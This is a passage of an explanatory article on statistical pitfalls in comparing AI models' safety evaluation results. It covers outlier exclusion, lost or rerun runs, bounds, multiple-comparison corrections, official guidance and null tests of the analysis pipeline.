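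Unequal numbers of runs can distort the false-positive rate even when no runs are excluded. Suppose the erratic model has 100 runs and the steady model has 400, and the erratic model's variance is four times as large. Shuffling weights the two variances in the wrong proportions, so a permutation test on the plain averages gives false positives about 18% of the time. In large samples, this problem disappears if both models have the same number of runs.

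Very small samples also limit the test. Three runs per model allow only 20 arrangements, and at least two always tie for the largest gap in either direction, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.10. A permutation test also cannot account for a decision that a person made by eye, unless that person repeats it for thousands of shuffles.

### Repeating the exclusion in a bootstrap

A bootstrap produces a confidence interval without assuming that the models are identical. The program draws *n* runs at random from each model's own *n* runs, with replacement, so some runs appear more than once and others not at all. It then applies the exclusion rule to each new sample and records the gap between the models. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the gaps form the interval. The exclusion limits change from sample to sample, as they would in new data, so the interval includes the uncertainty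 that an ordinary standard error omits.

A well-known method in machine learning is to compare algorithms by their interquartile mean, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends. Researchers pool an algorithm's scores over all tasks and runs, drop the lowest and highest quarters, and average the rest. To get a confidence interval, they resample the runs within each task and recalculate the interquartile mean each time. This resampling is essential because, for normally distributed scores, an ordinary t test on the middle half of the data would find a false difference in about 34% of comparisons.

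The interquartile mean suits noisy tests of skill better than tests for rare harm. If fewer than a quarter of an agent's results are violations, its interquartile mean violation rate is zero, and resampling will usually give zero too.

The bootstrap is also only approximate. With ten normally distributed runs per model and none excluded, the simple version gives intervals about 11% too narrow, so it produces a false positive roughly 8% of the time. That is lower than the 10.9% calculated for a 2-sigma filter in large samples, but still above the intended 5%. A permutation test is safer for a comparison that depends on ten runs.

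### Correcting the p-value for the runs removed

*Valid Inference Corrected for Outlier Removal* by Chen and Bien describes a third approach. The evaluator applies the outlier-removal rule once, then calculates the p-value conditional on which points the rule removed.

The method holds everything else in the data fixed and finds which values of the gap between two models would have led the rule to remove the same runs. It does this by solving a set of quadratic equations, then compares the observed gap with a normal distribution restricted to those values. This works for any rule that can be written as quadratic inequalities in the scores, such as a sigma rule, which compares a squared distance from the mean with a multiple of the variance. It doesn't work when someone looks at a plot and removes the runs that seem odd.

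Chen and Bien tested the method on simulated regressions with 100 observations, five of them outliers. It kept the false-positive rate at 5%, while the usual test on the data left after outlier removal did not. One version, which estimates the noise level from the data, kept acceptable power. Another, which doesn't estimate the noise level, lost substantial power and can't produce confidence intervals. The method also requires normally distributed noise, and it can't correct an average that still includes undetected faulty scores. Their R package, outference, implements the method.

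Chen and Bien point out that finding the outliers in one half of the runs and testing the other half would still leave outliers in the half being tested.

### Bounds for runs without a result

None of these methods corrects for excluding runs by status. If model B's violating runs time out and are excluded, a permutation test will detect a real difference between the recorded results of A and B, but the exclusion caused that difference.

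Bounds require no assumption about why runs are missing. The evaluator calculates each model's violation rate twice, once counting all its missing runs as violations and once counting none of them. In the earlier timeout example, A had 20 violations in 200 runs (10%), and B had 10 in the 190 that finished. B's rate over all 200 runs is therefore between 5% and 10%. The gap between the models is between 0 and 5 percentage points, so they could be equally safe.

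To test for a difference between models, the evaluator fills in the missing results in the way that makes the difference least significant, and reports it only if it is still significant. The false-positive rate then can't exceed the nominal rate, because the true results are one of the possible ways to fill in the missing ones. But if each model loses 5% of its runs, the bounds on the difference are 10 percentage points apart, however many runs the evaluator adds. Bounds are useful when only a small share of runs is lost, so evaluators have a good reason to limit losses.

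Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AGIBenchmark*, use bounds as a last resort. They tested fifteen open-weight models on 24 everyday, business and technical tasks under several conditions, for a total of 1,080 runs. If the server or the agent software fails, they rerun the task once with the same seed and keep both records. If the rerun also yields no score, they report the result twice, counting the run first as a failure and then as a success. To compare two conditions, they count the missing runs as failures in one condition and successes in the other, then swap them, which gives the widest possible range for the difference.

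They never treat a run as missing if it used up its budget or ended because the model wrote its tool call in a format the software couldn't read, since both are things the model did. One small model ended 60 of its 72 runs with unreadable tool calls, and all 60 count. No run lacked a score, so the bounds equaled the ordinary results.

### Reruns and rules fixed in advance

Rerunning a failed run is usually better than dropping it, as long as the decision to rerun doesn't depend on the score. If a model commits violations in 10% of its runs, and an evaluator reruns each violating run once because it looks wrong and keeps the second result, the measured rate falls to 1%.

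A milder version is easier to miss. Suppose a fifth of all runs contain a technical fault that has no effect on the result. If the evaluator looks for faults only in runs with violations and reruns the faulty ones, the measured violation rate falls from 10% to 8.2%. An evaluator who does this only for the new release gives it an advantage of almost two percentage points.

In *Async-RBench*, Zeng, Ou and colleagues (2026) repeated runs that failed because of infrastructure. They tested nine agents on 200 tasks, three times each under two conditions. Each new run replaced the failed one, so every agent still had 600 runs per condition. An agent that stopped before the key event in a task got a zero for it, which counted in the average. People who checked 405 runs disagreed with the automatic grader on 3.4% of the scored items. All of these disagreements came from infrastructure failures, and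 Zeng and colleagues fixed the faults and repeated every affected run.

A rerun with the same seed can still produce a different result. In the *AGIBenchmark* study, a handover between rented machines caused eleven runs to happen twice. The three pairs run on the same machine setup were identical token for token. In the other eight pairs, the two runs used different graphics drivers, and every pair differed, five of them in the score or in whether the agent received a planned correction. An evaluator free to choose between two such copies could pick the one with the result they preferred. Zhu and colleagues instead kept the copy assigned by a table drawn up before the runs.

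In *ETA*, Chen, Huai and colleagues (2026) apply the same principle to a whole evaluation of a robot-control agent. Before running 40 simulated tasks with ten seeds each, they fixed the tasks, models, prompts and budgets in writing. Their software hides overall results until the set is complete, which makes it harder for the totals to influence how they handle a lost run.

Such a list can also include a rule that if either model loses its run on a task, both models' runs on that task are dropped, so the models are compared on the same tasks. Suppose two equally good models, A and B, would each solve 80 of 100 easy tasks and 20 of 100 hard ones, but B loses 30 hard runs to crashes unrelated to whether it would have solved them. Dropping only B's runs gives it a success rate of about 55%, against 50% for A. Dropping A's runs on the same 30 tasks brings A to about 55% as well.

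Dropping both runs in a pair doesn't help when a run's result affects whether it is lost. In the timeout example, removing the ten partner runs would leave A's expected violation rate at 10% and B's at 5.3%. That case needs bounds or a transcript that shows what B did before time ran out.

### Shared prompts and many models

Pairing two models' results prompt by prompt, as Miller recommends, gives a more precise estimate of the gap between their scores. If both models' scores have the same spread and a correlation of 0.5, pairing reduces the standard error of the gap by 29%. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six small models on the same 1,497 exam questions. Pairing reduced the standard error of a gap from about 1.6 to 1.3 percentage points.

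Excluding outliers can still inflate the false-positive rate when two models are compared on the same prompts. If the paired differences are normally distributed, a 2-sigma rule gives a calculated false-positive rate of 10.9%. With pass/fail results, each difference is −1, 0 or 1. If two similar models disagree on fewer than about 11% of prompts, a 3-sigma rule deletes every disagreement, and the models appear identical. A permutation test for paired data swaps the two models' results on randomly chosen prompts, then repeats the exclusion.

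Comparing many models makes false positives more likely, just as trying several exclusion rules does. Four models make six pairs, which would give a 26% chance of at least one false positive if the tests were independent. Pairs that share a model are not independent. When Mandujano Reyes simulated four equal models on 400 shared questions, at least one false difference appeared in 19% of the simulations.

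The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For six tests the threshold becomes 0.83%, and in the simulation the chance of any false difference fell to 4.2%. Holm's version uses that threshold for the smallest p-value, then a looser one for each larger p-value (5% divided by five, then by four), stopping when a p-value misses its threshold. It gives the same protection against false positives and never finds fewer differences than Bonferroni. Another option is to start with an analysis of variance (ANOVA), a single test of whether any of the models differ, which gave false positives in 5.2% of the simulations.

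Among the six real models, 5 of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and 3 did afterwards. One of those three narrowly missed significance under a slightly different but equally defensible statistical model, with a p-value of 0.0034 against a threshold of 0.0033.

These corrections assume that each test has the right false-positive rate. After a 2-sigma filter, six independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false difference about 50% of the time. The Bonferroni correction would reduce that only to about 17%. An evaluator who mainly wants to know whether a new release is less safe than its predecessor can avoid most of these false differences by specifying that one comparison in advance.

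### What official guidance covers

Published guidance has more on recording faults than on excluding scores. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting results. The announcement does not mention discarding runs.

NIST's *New Report*, which introduced NIST AI 800-3 in February, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the exact questions in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is its expected performance on all questions of that kind, and it is more uncertain because the benchmark contains only a sample of them. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. If an evaluator reruns the same prompts many times and then claims that one model is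 safer in general, the standard error is too small for that claim and a false positive is more likely, even if the average includes every run.

*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the draft guide. It advises evaluators who find a problem to document it, consider rerunning the affected part, and record what they did. It also says it is best practice to preregister, which means agreeing on the method before collecting data. Preregistration would rule out choosing a cut-off after seeing the result, but the debugging advice gives no rule for when evaluators may drop a score. The document excludes refusal tests, most agent evaluations and tests of how models tend to behave, which together make up much of safety testing.

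### Testing the pipeline on one model

Chandrahas (2026) warns in *evalci* that one model's results can differ between runs by more than the published gap between two models. A team can check whether its method mistakes such variation for a real difference by repeating the null test, which compares two random groups of one model's runs as if they came from two models. The team needs at least twice as many stored runs of that model as the planned comparison will use per model. Each repetition should cover the whole analysis, including every exclusion rule, the statistical test and any correction for multiple tests.

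If the method works, about 5% of the repetitions will report a significant difference. As Fonnesu and Kuczewski note for their own simulations, 10,000 repetitions of a correct test will normally give a result between 4.6% and 5.4%. But extra repetitions can't make up for a small collection of runs. Twenty stored runs may include no extreme scores, in which case a harmful rule would have nothing to remove.

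A person who decides which runs to exclude can repeat the comparison twenty times, but not thousands of times. They should not know that the groups they are comparing came from the same model. A correct procedure would find a false difference in one of the twenty comparisons on average, and in four or more only 1.6% of the time.

The stored runs should vary in the same ways as the runs in the real comparison. If the team will test the old model in March and the new one in June, perhaps on different machines, runs from a single afternoon will understate the chance variation. It's better to also compare two batches of runs from the same model, collected under those conditions.

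Passing the check doesn't rule out bias from exclusion by status. Both groups come from the same model, so they time out and refuse at the same rates, and the losses cancel. To estimate the effect of unequal losses, the team can delete half the violating runs from one group before the analysis and count the false differences again. To test for Karch's problem, it can double each score's distance from the average in one group only.

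A method can also have a low false-positive rate because it never detects any difference. A MAD rule applied to rare violations deletes them all, so the measured rate is always zero for both groups and the false-positive rate is 0%. The team should therefore add a known difference to one group, large enough to matter for safety, and count how often the analysis detects it. With ten runs per model and a standard deviation of 9.5 points, even a correct t test on all the runs would detect a true six-point gap only about 27% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would require about 40 runs per model.
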